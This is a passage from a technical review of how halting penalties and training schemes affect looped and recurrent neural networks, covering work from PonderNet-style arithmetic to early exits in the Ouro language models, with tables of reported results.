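Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, found something similar and also examined the network's inner workings. They used PonderNet's loss to train a single-layer looped transformer that had no information about digit positions. They wrote numbers with the last digit first, so 23 + 18 = 41 became 32 + 81 = 14, which let the network write its answer in the order in which carries travel.

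| Digits in training | Over 99% accurate up to | Average of the prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 13 digits | 2 loops |
| 1–20 | 34 digits | 4 loops |
| 1–40 | 72 digits | 8 loops |

The network computes the digits of the answer in order. Ibrahimli and colleagues measured the probability of the correct digit after every loop. For each digit, it rose sharply at one point in the run, and that point came later for later digits. Probes could decode a digit's position at about the same loop, and the network's state also changed most then. The gate's stopping probability rose soon afterwards. The network used more loops on sums longer than any in training.

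This comes closer to identifying an algorithm than the arithmetic experiments did. The evidence is still only observational, as Ibrahimli and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not change a carry inside the network and check whether the later digits changed too.

The penalty did not force these networks into a short procedure. The network trained on up to 20 digits took tens of loops on long sums, although its prior averages four. Under the formula from Moosa and colleagues, with $\lambda_p = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.01$, each extra loop adds about 0.003 to the loss, so waiting 20 more loops adds about 0.06. Guessing a digit at random gives a loss of 2.3, so the network has a lower loss if it waits until the digit is ready. A much larger penalty per loop might have favoured working on several digits at once, but the experiments did not include one. The weight $\beta$ was the same throughout,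 and $\lambda_p$ changed together with the length of the training sums.

Ibrahimli and colleagues also trained a version without halting, which always ran 40 loops. It learned sums of up to 20 digits but did much worse than the halting networks on sums of 21 to 30 digits. They conclude that adaptive halting helps the method extend to longer numbers.

The comparison doesn't isolate halting, though. PonderNet's loss scores the answer after every loop, so dropping it removed those scores as well as the gate and the penalty. A network that has to be right only after loop 40 can use a fixed-horizon procedure that produces no usable digits before the end, while the halting network is rewarded for having each digit ready as soon as possible. The scores alone might produce the digit-by-digit order, just as fixed weights on every answer were enough for good early exits in modular arithmetic. A third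 network, trained with fixed loss weights on every loop's answer and no gate, would test this. The version without halting was also run only once, compared with three seeds for the halting networks.

### Charging for each step of a search

Most of these experiments changed the loss weights or the prior, or removed the gate. Graves varied a simple penalty per step but did not compare the cores. In *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang varied such a penalty in an agent that searches before it acts.

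In a packing game, the agent has nine items, each with a weight and a value, and adds them one at a time to a knapsack that holds up to 20 pounds. Before each choice, it can explore the consequences in a search tree. A neural network decides which branch to look at next, when to stop searching and which item to take. Reinforcement learning trains all these decisions together, and each step reduces the reward by a fixed amount, from 0 to 0.008. The penalty can therefore affect how the agent searches as well as how long.

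In the ordinary game, where a perfect result scores 1, the agent took 7.9 steps per decision with a penalty of 0.0001 and 3.0 with a penalty of 0.002. Its score fell from 0.981 to 0.933, and the penalty itself accounted for more than a third of that drop. Either a shorter version of the same search or a more efficient search could explain these results.

A harder version adds 2 points for finding the best possible packing, so a perfect result scores 3. The last column of the table is an estimate with the charges added back. It assumes about four decisions per game, roughly what Wang's results for fixed-length searches imply.

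| Charge per step | Steps per decision | Score after charges | Score before charges (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19.8 | 2.672 | 2.67 |
| 0.0005 | 9.8 | 2.789 | 2.81 |
| 0.004 | 7.9 | 2.611 | 2.74 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | 2.108 | 2.34 |

A small penalty halved the length of the agent's search and raised its score, even after the penalty was subtracted. Cutting an unchanged search in half would not normally improve its results, so the penalty probably changed how the agent searched. It may have done this by making training easier. Without a penalty, an agent that always took 19 steps scored 2.767, while one that chose when to stop scored 2.672, so a long search can do better than the second agent did. The second agent seems to have learned to use its long searches badly, and the penalty may have helped avoid this problem.

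Raising the penalty from 0.004 to 0.008 barely shortened the search, yet the estimated score before penalties fell by about 0.4. The average number of steps can't explain that drop. The agent may have explored worse branches or spent its steps on the wrong decisions, or training may have failed in some of the runs that Wang averaged. The results also don't change smoothly with the penalty. At 0.001 the agent took 14.0 steps, more than at 0.0005, so small differences between rows may be noise.

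Making the agent trained without a charge search only as long as the charged agent does at each decision would help to separate these explanations. Wang did not run this test, but instead compared the charged agents with separately trained agents whose search length was fixed.

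## What training lets a network stop or continue at any step?

If the core is unchanged, a halting penalty can shorten a run without harming the result only if the core already has a usable answer at the earlier step. An anytime procedure has a usable answer early and keeps it if the run continues, but training can produce either property without the other. Some networks reach a good answer early and then make it worse with further steps, while others can safely run for hundreds of steps but have no usable answer until late in the run.

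### From small problems to large ones

The first experiments used networks with no halting gate and no penalty for extra steps. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks to solve easy problems in a fixed number of steps, scored only the last answer, and then ran them for more steps on harder problems. These networks became known as *deep-thinking networks*. In one task, prefix sums, the network reads a string of bits and outputs 1 at each position where the number of ones so far is odd and 0 where it is even, so 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. The other two tasks are marking the shortest path through a maze and picking the best move in a chess puzzle.

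Networks trained for 10 steps on 32-bit strings got 31% of 40-bit strings entirely right in 10 steps. With more steps, the recurrent networks solved over 90% of the longer strings. Networks trained for 20 steps on 9×9 mazes solved about half of the 13×13 mazes in 20 steps and over 70% in 25.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also examined the network's intermediate answers. On a 40-bit string, a typical network settled the first bits first and reached the last bits only at the eleventh and final step. This resembles keeping a running total, except that the network handled three or four bits per step. The training loss scored only the last step, so training this way can still produce readable partial answers. Halfway through, though, the network has only the first part of the string right, which is useful only if partial answers count.

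The final accuracy figures use each answer from the step where the network was most confident. Choosing that step after the run partly hid what happened when the network ran for too long.

### Overthinking and random restarts

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that extra steps often turned a right answer into a wrong one, a problem they called *overthinking*. On 48-bit strings, the original design's accuracy peaked at 94.6% at step 42 and then collapsed.

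They made two changes. *Recall* gives the core the original problem again at every step. Without recall, the state holds the only copy of the problem, and an error in that copy can persist. The other change, *incremental progress training*, works like this when the longest training run is 30 steps:

1. Pick a random number $n$ from 0 to 29 and run the network for $n$ steps without recording gradients.
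2. Treat the resulting state as a new starting state, and run $k$ more steps, where $k$ is a random number from 1 to $30-n$.
3. Score the answer and adjust the weights, using gradients from those $k$ steps only.

The full loss can mix this score with the ordinary one at step 30.

This discourages counting. Suppose a network keeps a step counter in its state and saves a special operation for step 30, as the clerk who computes 9 × 8 saves the halving for the end. If one batch has $n = 12$ and $k = 7$, training scores the answer at step 19, before the halving, when it is still 72. Moving the halving to step 19 fixes that batch, but another batch might score the answer at step 26, and the network must not halve again before then. The loss over all batches is lowest when each step brings the answer closer from whatever state the network is in and leaves a finished answer alone. Cutting the gradient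 also discourages counting, because the first 12 steps get no credit for preparing a special finish.

After a restart, the network continues from its old state, so it keeps any counter stored there. But the count no longer indicates when the answer is due.

Incremental progress training gives early answers little training signal. Under these rules, the scored step averages about 23, and only 7% of the scores fall on the first ten steps. Weighting all 30 answers equally would give those steps a third of the signal.

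Bansal and colleagues tested each change alone and both together. The table gives the peak accuracy on problems harder than any in training, averaged over networks that reached at least 99% accuracy on their training problems.

| Training | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| With random restarts | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
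| With recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| With both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounts for most of the gain on strings and mazes. With both changes, the networks also solved 74% of 201×201 mazes, and their accuracy no longer fell when they kept running.

Random restarts also changed how quickly the core worked. On 512-bit strings, networks with recall reached peak accuracy at step 237 when trained with restarts and at step 466 when trained without them. Training penalized neither group for extra steps, so changing when it scored the answer was enough to change the core.

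In preliminary experiments, Bansal and colleagues also tried something close to a halting penalty. They weighted the loss by coefficients that grow with the step, so an error adds more to the loss the longer it lasts. These networks solved 72% of the 512-bit strings. They learned the training mazes almost perfectly and solved 93.8% of the 33×33 mazes, but none of the 59×59 ones. The time pressure may have produced a core that works only for shorter runs, but confirming this would require a control with equal weights on every step.

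### Reaching the same state from any start

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed path independence as an explanation for why some networks can keep running. A network is *path independent* if, for a given input, it ends up in the same state or the same repeating cycle of states wherever it starts. The rule $x \to x + 1$, which is a step counter, fails because its value always depends on the start and the number of steps. The rule $x \to (x+1)/2$ passes because it approaches 1 from any starting value. From 0 it gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, and from 9 it gives 5, 3, 2.

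Anil and colleagues measure this by running a network on two inputs until its states settle, then running it on each input again, starting from the other input's final state. Their *asymptotic alignment score* is the average cosine similarity between each input's old and new final states. A score of 1 means that the swap did not change the direction of the final states.

| Network | Score | Accuracy | Accuracy from the worst start found |
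| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

Across many networks, those with higher scores were also more accurate at depths well beyond those used in training. To test whether the link was causal, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks. Starting half of the examples from random noise raised both the score and the accuracy, as did running a random number of steps. Penalizing networks for reaching the same state from different starts lowered both.

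But path independence doesn't guarantee usable early answers. Some networks trained with random starts and only five layers did poorly at that depth but became perfect when they ran for much longer. These networks can safely keep running, but stopping them early would make their answers worse.

### Making the states settle

Path independence can also be part of the design. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, built a core that brings any two states closer together at every step:

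$$\|F(a) - F(b)\| \le K\,\|a - b\|, \qquad K < 1$$

The smallest $K$ that satisfies this is the core's Lipschitz constant. If $K$ is below 1, the core has exactly one fixed point for each input, a state that it leaves unchanged, and every run approaches it. After 30 steps, the distance between two runs is at most about 4% of its starting value if $K = 0.9$, and about a billionth if $K = 0.5$. Each step moves information only a short distance across the problem, so a core that settles too fast can't combine information from all of it. Bear and colleagues therefore keep $K$ just below 1.

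They compared this design with Bansal and colleagues' networks, using 32 channels instead of the original 400. With the constraint, 28 of 30 training runs scored above 90% on 512-bit strings, compared with 2 of 30 without it. However, settling does not guarantee a good answer. On the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the constrained network's tours of 15 cities averaged 3.99 in length. That was shorter than the 7.5 average for random tours, but longer than the 2.85 from always going to the nearest unvisited city.

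Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, give a condition under which further steps cannot change the answer:

$$\sum_{u \ge t} \|h_{u+1} - h_u\| < \mu(h_t)$$

The left side is the total distance the state still has to travel, and the margin $\mu(h_t)$ is how far it can move in any direction before the output layer would give a different answer. If the next move has length 0.08 and each later move is 10% shorter than the one before, the remaining distance is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. The answer is then final if the margin is 1, but might still change if the margin is 0.5. A halting penalty that removes only the steps after the answer is final shortens the computation without changing the answer.

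Viakhirev and colleagues encourage their network to settle by penalizing how far its state moves in the last step during training. On Sudoku puzzles harder than those in training, the network solved 19% at its trained depth and 34% with more steps. Without the penalty, its states drifted and it solved 3%. But a version without the built-in links between cells in the same row, column or box settled most strongly and solved no puzzles.

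Settling has other limits. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, showed that maze networks can learn a goal that matches the intended one only on the training mazes. More varied training mazes fixed some of these failures but did not improve performance on harder mazes. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a fixed point is the wrong target for a network that simulates a changing process, such as a cellular automaton, because the right state after 11 ticks generally differs from the right state after 10.

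### Computing an answer and keeping it

An overthinking network may never have computed the answer, or it may have computed the answer and then lost it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, using a task whose correct intermediate results are all known. A looped transformer simulates a small machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes state according to a table. The transformer processes one symbol per loop, so the answer for the fifth symbol appears at loop 5.

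When training scored only the network's answer for the last symbol, after as many loops as the sequence had symbols, the network was 100% accurate at loop 32 on sequences of 32 symbols. Its accuracy fell to 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. It had also computed the answers for the earlier symbols correctly, but had lost many of them by loop 32.

Zhou and colleagues then scored one randomly chosen symbol per sequence, still only after the last loop. If the scored symbol is the fifth, the network has to keep its answer from loop 5 until loop 32. Accuracy on the last symbol at loop 64 rose from 22% to 99.8%. Varying the last loop also helped. Networks that always stopped four loops after the last symbol had 30% accuracy at loop 64, compared with 86% for networks that stopped zero to eight loops after it, also four on average.

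They also tested whether random restarts help because the scored step varies or because the gradient stops at the restart. With the same random stopping loops, all three networks with full gradients learned the task and averaged 97.9% at loop 64. Only one of the three with cut gradients learned it, and its accuracy fell to 27% by loop 96. In this setting, the benefit came from varying the stopping time. Bansal and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the restarts add something beyond a varied stopping time. Without the restarts but with a random stopping step, their accuracy on 512-bit strings was 90% instead of 97%, though the results varied considerably between networks.

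Stopping a token may cause errors even if the network would have kept its answer. Some halting networks freeze the state of each stopped token while other tokens continue to read it. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position at the loop where its answer first appeared, accuracy on the last symbol fell from 100% to 4%, in the same networks that had kept 99.8% of their answers. Waiting two more loops before freezing restored accuracy to 99.8%. Storing the answers elsewhere and letting the states continue also worked. In Bansal and colleagues' maze network, freezing each pixel when its answer arrived left all 32 test mazes unsolved, while freezing four steps later solved all of them. A gate based only on whether the answer is finished would therefore stop these tokens too soon.

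The stopping rule used in training also affects which computation a network learns. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on up to 60. When the number of loops in training always equalled the number of digits, some runs produced networks that handled much longer numbers, while others produced networks that failed soon after 20 digits. Randomly adding or subtracting up to five loops made results more consistent across runs, raised typical accuracy, and made the answers less sensitive to the number of loops. Varying the number by up to ten loops gave lower accuracy than varying it by up to five.

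Kuo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a network with a random stopping rule and no penalty on steps. On three of four tasks, this network had the highest accuracy when they picked the best loop for each input in hindsight. That measure ignores the learned stopping rule, so the result indicates a difference in the core. However, the rule could also stabilise a poor procedure. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) likewise got the best results on long chains of facts by varying the number of loops during training, but very long chains still led to overthinking.

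Similar effects appear in language models. *dLoop* (2026) adds loops to a model that writes text by repeatedly refining it. When run without the extra loops, the model reached 71.7% accuracy if it had been trained only with two extra loops, and 75.0% if it had been trained at several depths. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this dependence on training depth. It shows that, on graph problems, the best weights for a looped block balance spreading information through the graph against the error left at the training depth, so the block benefits from extra loops only within a limited range.

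### Scoring every step or only the last

The Tiny Recursive Model, a small looped network for puzzles, is scored at many points in its run during training. According to *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), the network runs a block of updates, its answer is scored, and the next block starts from the resulting state, with no gradient passing back to the earlier block.

This seems to favour early answers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that one such model solved 38.25% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 after its first step and 40.5% at the end. There was no comparison model trained with a loss on only the last step, so the puzzles may explain part of the pattern. Good early answers also don't make it safe to continue. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a Tiny Recursive Model peaked at a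 depth of 468 layers on hard Sudoku puzzles and then overwrote correct cells. A design that carries a weighted summary of all its earlier outputs kept improving, to 90.9%.

Hakimi's *Form Follows Function* (2026) instead puts a loss only on the last outer step. Its *Recursive Stem Model* keeps much of the Tiny Recursive Model's architecture but uses the earlier steps as a warm-up, with no gradient passing back through them. Hakimi argues that scoring only the last step rewards the network for ending up right rather than for being right early, which leaves room for intermediate states that are inconsistent but useful. The model solved 97.5% of the hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with about 87% for the Tiny Recursive Model. It was trained with about 20 outer steps and could run for about 20,000 without losing accuracy.

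It is unclear how much of this comes from the last-step loss, because Hakimi changed several parts of the training at once and did not test them separately. The number of outer steps also grew during training and was at its maximum for only 5% of it, so many of the later warm-up steps had been last steps earlier in training. Because the gradient almost never crosses from one outer step to the one before, training can't reward a step for setting up the next. The two-step gradient-descent plan, in which a poor first step makes a better second step possible, would be hard to learn this way unless both steps fitted inside one outer step.

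Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, still put a loss only on the last step but let the gradient flow through the whole run, and compared this with putting a loss on every step. The task was to decide whether one node in a graph can be reached from another, and information could travel only one edge per step. In all but the narrowest networks, scoring every step made performance worse on paths longer than those in training. If the target is five edges away, the network can't have the information to answer after one step, so it can lower that step's loss only by guessing from superficial clues. Chen also trained a looped transformer with ACT. Its number of steps barely grew with the length of the path, and its accuracy fell to chance on paths of eight or more edges.

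Chen's last step was random, which narrows the contrast. If the last step is equally likely to be any from 1 to 12, a loss on the last answer alone is the same on average as a loss with equal weights on all 12 answers. Adding a loss at every step of these runs shifts weight towards the early answers, because every run includes step 1 but only one in twelve reaches step 12.

Early weighting helped in Popescu and colleagues' arithmetic task, where each loop can read the whole expression and the core had the capacity to do more per step. On the graph, a path of five edges takes at least five steps, whatever the core computes. Scoring only the last step avoids rewarding guesses, but the early states may then contain no answer that the output layer can read. If a halting penalty later made the network stop at those states, it would lose the answer and could recover it only by changing the core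 or the output layer.

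## Do large looped language models change how they compute, or only when they stop?

Large looped language models can often stop early and still give good answers, so a halting penalty could shorten their computation without changing it. It is harder to tell whether the penalty also changed their core. All four released Ouro models were trained with a gate and a penalty, and no matching models trained without them have been released for comparison. Evidence about the core must therefore come from smaller models trained from scratch. In some of those runs, the penalty left three of the four loops doing almost nothing.

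### What each loop adds

Ouro comes in two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and each also has a "Thinking" version trained further on written reasoning. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) ran all four models with the same number of loops for every token, which amounts to a forced exit. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on tasks that require a written answer. The two Thinking rows average the same six tests, so they can be compared. The rows for the ordinary models use other tests, and the 1.4B average includes one that the 2.6B average leaves out.

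| Model | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro 1.4B | 35.8 | 60.5 | 64.2 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 59.3 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 37.7 | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 48.9 | 61.8 | 62.1 |

Scores fell by 0.3 to 3.7 points when the fourth loop was left out, and by at least 13 points when the third was left out as well. After a single loop, some scores were close to zero.

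How much accuracy the model loses by stopping early also depends on the subject. Zhu and colleagues scored Ouro after each loop on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. In elementary mathematics, accuracy was 31% after one loop, not much better than guessing, and rose to 62%, 75% and 79% over the next three. On questions about global facts, the later loops together raised the first loop's score by only 8%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping helps the model work with its knowledge but doesn't add to it.

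Stopping each token separately works better than stopping every token after the same number of loops. Mishra and colleagues stopped a token once its total exit probability reached a threshold, and later tokens reused the last records that token had stored. In the larger Thinking model, a threshold of 0.3 averaged 2.3 loops and scored 58.5%, almost ten points higher than running two loops for every token. A threshold of 0.5 averaged 3.0 loops and scored 62.0%, about the same as running all four loops.

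These savings required no change to the core's weights. One model, the ordinary 2.6B, failed badly when prompt tokens could stop early, but running just the first two prompt tokens through all four loops fixed the problem.

Some looped models cannot stop early. Nanbeige4.2-3B has two loops and no exit gate, and when Mishra and colleagues stopped it after the first, its text degenerated and its score fell to zero. Ouro's training scores the answer after every loop, which probably explains why its output is usable after the second and third loops. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Ouro's output after one loop is nearly as bad on some tasks.

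### Tokens settle early and the gate fires late

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, looked at when the loops stop changing the model's choice of token. They studied eight models from four families and counted a token as decided at the earliest loop after which the model's top choice never changes. In six of the eight, including all four Ouro models, between 76% and 89% of answer tokens were decided at the first loop. Later loops mostly increased the model's confidence in a choice it had already made.

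The near-zero scores after one loop show that one loop isn't enough, even though most tokens are decided there. The percentages count single tokens, and a solution needs many of them. On mathematics problems, the 1.4B model decided 82% of its tokens at the first loop. If the other 18% were spread at random, only about 2% of 20-token passages would have no tokens changed by later loops. A token that changes isn't always wrong at first, but a single wrong number can make everything after it wrong.

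Olszowiec and colleagues also found that Ouro's gate fires 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the decision. Those figures can't describe Ouro in normal use. They ran the models for six loops, although Ouro trained with four, and the gate fired at these average points:

| Model | Token decided at loop | Gate fires at loop | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.79 | 5.86 | 4.07 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 1.76 | 5.58 | 3.82 |
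| Ouro 2.6B | 1.44 | 4.78 | 3.34 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 1.51 | 4.71 | 3.20 |

In every row the gate fires after the fourth loop, by which time a normal run has already ended. If the model ran only four loops and the decision times stayed the same, the average gap would be at most about 2.2 to 2.6.

Olszowiec and colleagues also defined "firing" more strictly than Ouro's own stopping rule does. They counted the gate as firing once its output rose above 0.5 and stayed there, whereas Ouro's rule adds up the exit probabilities. If the gate returns 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, it never fires by the first definition, but the total exit probability reaches 0.58 after two loops, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the token there. This explains how the same gate can appear to fire so late in one study and produce averages of two to three loops in the other.

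Stopping earlier therefore saves less than a gap of four loops suggests. Olszowiec and colleagues did not test the saving in this study, because they ran every loop for every token.

### The gate compared with simpler rules

If the states already show when an answer is ready, a rule added after training should do about as well as the trained gate. Popescu and colleagues tested this on the ordinary 1.4B and 2.6B models with six multiple-choice benchmarks, for twelve cases in total. Their simple rules stop the model when, for example, the top answer is probable enough or the state has almost stopped changing. For each case, they used separate data to choose the best simple rule and its threshold.

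The chosen rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve cases, less accurate in six, and tied in one. It used fewer loops in seven cases, including three where it was also more accurate. No simple rule beat the gate's accuracy by more than 0.3 points. The gate's largest accuracy lead was 1.8 points, on OpenBookQA with the 2.6B model, but it used 3.78 loops there, compared with 2.63 for the chosen rule.

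So neither is clearly better, and Pagadala's study of the same gate showed that changing how thresholds are picked can reverse such a ranking. Still, the result suggests that much of the information about when to stop is available in Ouro's states without a trained gate. Popescu and colleagues did not retrain Ouro, so we can't tell from their result whether joint training made those states worse, as it seems to have done in the small arithmetic networks.

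### Exits that barely respond to difficulty

Ouro's gate does little to send easy tokens out early and keep hard ones in the loop, as a gate that responded to difficulty would. Mishra and colleagues found that tokens leave mostly at loop 2 or loop 3, depending on the threshold, and almost never at loop 1. Most tokens also leave at the same loop as the token before them. In the Thinking models, with a threshold of 0.3, nearly all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated tokens left at loop 2.

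Olszowiec and colleagues found something similar with whole problems. The number of times the top choice changed per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. In Ouro 1.4B, the loop at which the gate's output peaked also differed by only 0.08.

Mishra and colleagues attribute the clustering to the prior, which Ouro's training applies to every token separately. Suppose four tokens differ so much that each should exit at a different one of the four loops with certainty. Their average exit distribution matches the uniform prior exactly, but each token's own distribution is as far from uniform as possible, with a divergence of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The penalty therefore pushes each token to spread its exit probability over all four loops, whatever its difficulty.

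They propose applying the penalty to the average exit distribution $\bar{p}$ of all $N$ tokens in a training batch instead:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \pi) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, \pi)$$

In the example, the new penalty is zero.

The prior may not be the whole explanation for the released models, because their gates also went through Ouro's second training stage, which has no prior. That stage's loss covers only the decisions from loop 2 onwards, which might help explain why so few tokens leave at loop 1.

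### Repeated stages and drift

Ouro's loops resemble one another internally. In ordinary transformers, layers tend to work in stages. Some layers mainly gather information from other tokens, and the last ones refine the prediction of the next token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that each loop in the looped models they studied goes through a full set of these stages. Ouro's attention pattern within a loop closely resembles that of the Llama models, although Ouro was trained as a looped model from the start.

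In Ouro, each loop ends with a state that is ready to predict a token, so the end of a loop is a natural place to stop the computation. If the model continues, the early layers of the next loop turn that state back into a less finished form before refining it again.

Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 loops. In Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a loop, each layer's state soon approached its own fixed point. In Ouro 1.4B, the states kept drifting, and at depths well beyond the four loops used in training, the stages drifted with them.

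The drift reduces accuracy somewhat. When Olszowiec and colleagues used each loop's state to predict the next token of the prompt, Ouro 1.4B was right 60.5% of the time at its best loop, the third or fourth, and 58.0% at the sixth. They conclude that Ouro learned a four-step pipeline rather than a process that keeps improving. This conclusion fits the 1.4B model better than the 2.6B. The larger model lost only 0.2 points by the sixth loop, and its late steps were usually less than a quarter as long as its early ones.

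The Thinking models predicted the prompt best at the first or second loop on most datasets, and then got worse. But they solve far more problems with three loops than with two, so how well they predict the prompt is a poor guide to how well they reason.

Ouro's architecture can account for its drift without a halting penalty, even though Ouro is the only one of Blayney and colleagues' four models with an exit gate. In another experiment, they looped untrained 12-layer models with random weights. None of the designs was stable unless the loop received the prompt again at each pass, and Ouro's loop doesn't receive it. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable even when the prompt was supplied at each pass.

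They also tested stability by training small versions of Parcae with 140 million parameters. These models update their state as

$$h_{t+1} = \rho\,h_t + Be + R(h_t, e)$$

where $e$ is the embedded prompt, $B$ is a learned matrix and $R$ stands for the transformer layers. The number $\rho$ sets how much of the old state carries over directly. Below 1, this direct path shrinks the difference between two states at every loop, much like the constraint in Bear and colleagues' networks. At 1, it keeps the whole difference.

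Blayney and colleagues trained these models with a random number of loops, eight on average and at most 16, and then ran them for up to 128. With $\rho = 1$, the states kept growing, the stages drifted, and the predictions got worse beyond the trained range. Models with lower $\rho$ stayed stable. This single number in the core therefore determined whether extra loops destabilised the model. The experiment had no halting penalty, so it can't show whether a penalty would move a model from one behaviour to the other.

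### Retraining with a different prior

Zhu and colleagues varied the penalty in a smaller version of Ouro with 776 million parameters. They trained it on 20 billion tokens with a uniform prior and with nine geometric priors, whose chance of stopping at each loop ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. They kept everything else the same, including the penalty's weight, and repeated each setting with several random seeds. The uniform prior gave the lowest training loss, and the gap grew as the geometric priors favoured earlier exits more strongly. Loss under the geometric priors also fluctuated more late in training.

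Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker training of the later loops, which would mean that reweighting changed the core. But an unchanged core could also produce such a gap if the plotted loss weights each answer by its exit probability, as Ouro's training objective does. Suppose the four loops have losses of 2.20, 2.05, 2.01 and 2.00 in both models. The average loss is 2.07 if exits are spread evenly over the loops, and 2.18 if they follow the strongest geometric prior, with 90% at the first loop.

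Zhu and colleagues also report, without figures, that the models trained with the uniform prior were more accurate at the same average number of loops. Earlier stopping alone can't explain that, so either the cores differed or the gates differed in which tokens they stopped. Forcing the models to exit at each loop would show which.

If the cores did differ, the effect was the opposite of the one in modular arithmetic, where moderate weighting towards early answers improved results at every depth. This may be because the arithmetic network could do more work in its first loop, while a language model of this size may have little spare capacity there.

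### A penalty that emptied the later loops

Mishra and colleagues also trained models with 160 million parameters and four loops from scratch. They compared the per-token penalty with the penalty on the average, using the same 20 billion tokens in the same order. They tested each penalty with a uniform prior and with geometric and Poisson priors that favoured the first two loops. With the per-token penalty, most tokens exited at loop 3 or 4. Under the Poisson prior, most exits stayed at loop 4 for much of training and then moved to loop 3 almost all at once, while exits at loops 1 and 2 hardly changed.

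The penalty on the average produced a much wider mix of exits. The table gives the share of neighbouring tokens whose exits were at least two loops apart in a 2,048-token sample text.

| Prior | Penalty on each token | Penalty on the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1.9% | 13.2% |
| Geometric | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| Poisson | 0.2% | 19.2% |

Many of the early exits make sense. In one passage, the model with the penalty on the average stopped after a single loop at "lack", "part" and "result", where the next tokens were "of", "of" and a comma. The model with the per-token penalty also stopped earlier at these words than at their neighbours, but at loop 2 instead of loop 3. It had apparently learned a similar ordering of difficulty but used a narrower range of loop counts.

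With the Poisson prior, both models averaged about three loops, but the two forms of the penalty led to very different exits. This doesn't yet show that the models have different cores, because Mishra and colleagues compared them only at their own exits and after all four loops. Comparing the cores would also require each model's loss when it is forced to exit after loops 1, 2 and 3.

Further training gives a better hint of whether the computation changes. At first, the models with the penalty on the average predicted text worse when tokens actually stopped than when every token ran all four loops. Mishra and colleagues then continued training with actual stops on every second step, scoring each token only at its exit. Afterwards, the models predicted better with stopping than with all four loops. The steps with stops trained the core and not the gate, so the core had probably adapted to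 stopping. But those steps had no penalty, so the improvement came from training with early exits, not from a halting penalty.

The clearest change in computation came from runs that Mishra and colleagues regarded as failures. They first used a constant penalty weight of 0.1, the value from Ouro's early training. The model did all its work in the first loop, where its state changed greatly, and the next three loops barely changed it. They then trained for 500 million tokens with no penalty before phasing it in, but the later loops stopped doing useful work as soon as the penalty took effect.

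Truncation can't produce this result, because if the core had stayed the same, the later loops would still have changed the state whenever they ran. The first loop may now do their computation (relocation), or the model may have lost it. Mishra and colleagues call the behaviour suboptimal, which suggests that the model lost at least some of it.

All three priors put at least a quarter of the exit probability on the first loop, which may explain the collapse. A strong penalty therefore gives the first answer a large share of the training signal before the loops have learned to divide the work. A much gentler schedule, which raised the penalty to only 0.01 after 5 billion tokens and 0.05 after 20 billion, avoided the problem.

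The penalty's strength alone doesn't determine whether it harms the later loops. In the runs by Marchenko and colleagues, a larger weight protected those loops by spreading the exits out again. Ouro started with a weight of 0.1, and its later loops clearly do useful work. Mishra and colleagues had removed the normalisation between loops and started each layer with a very small contribution to the state, and both changes may make it easier for a loop to do nothing. Their runs show that a halting penalty can restructure a looped language model, but finding out whether the same thing happened to Ouro in a milder form would require retraining it without its penalty.

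## What does a length penalty do to written reasoning?

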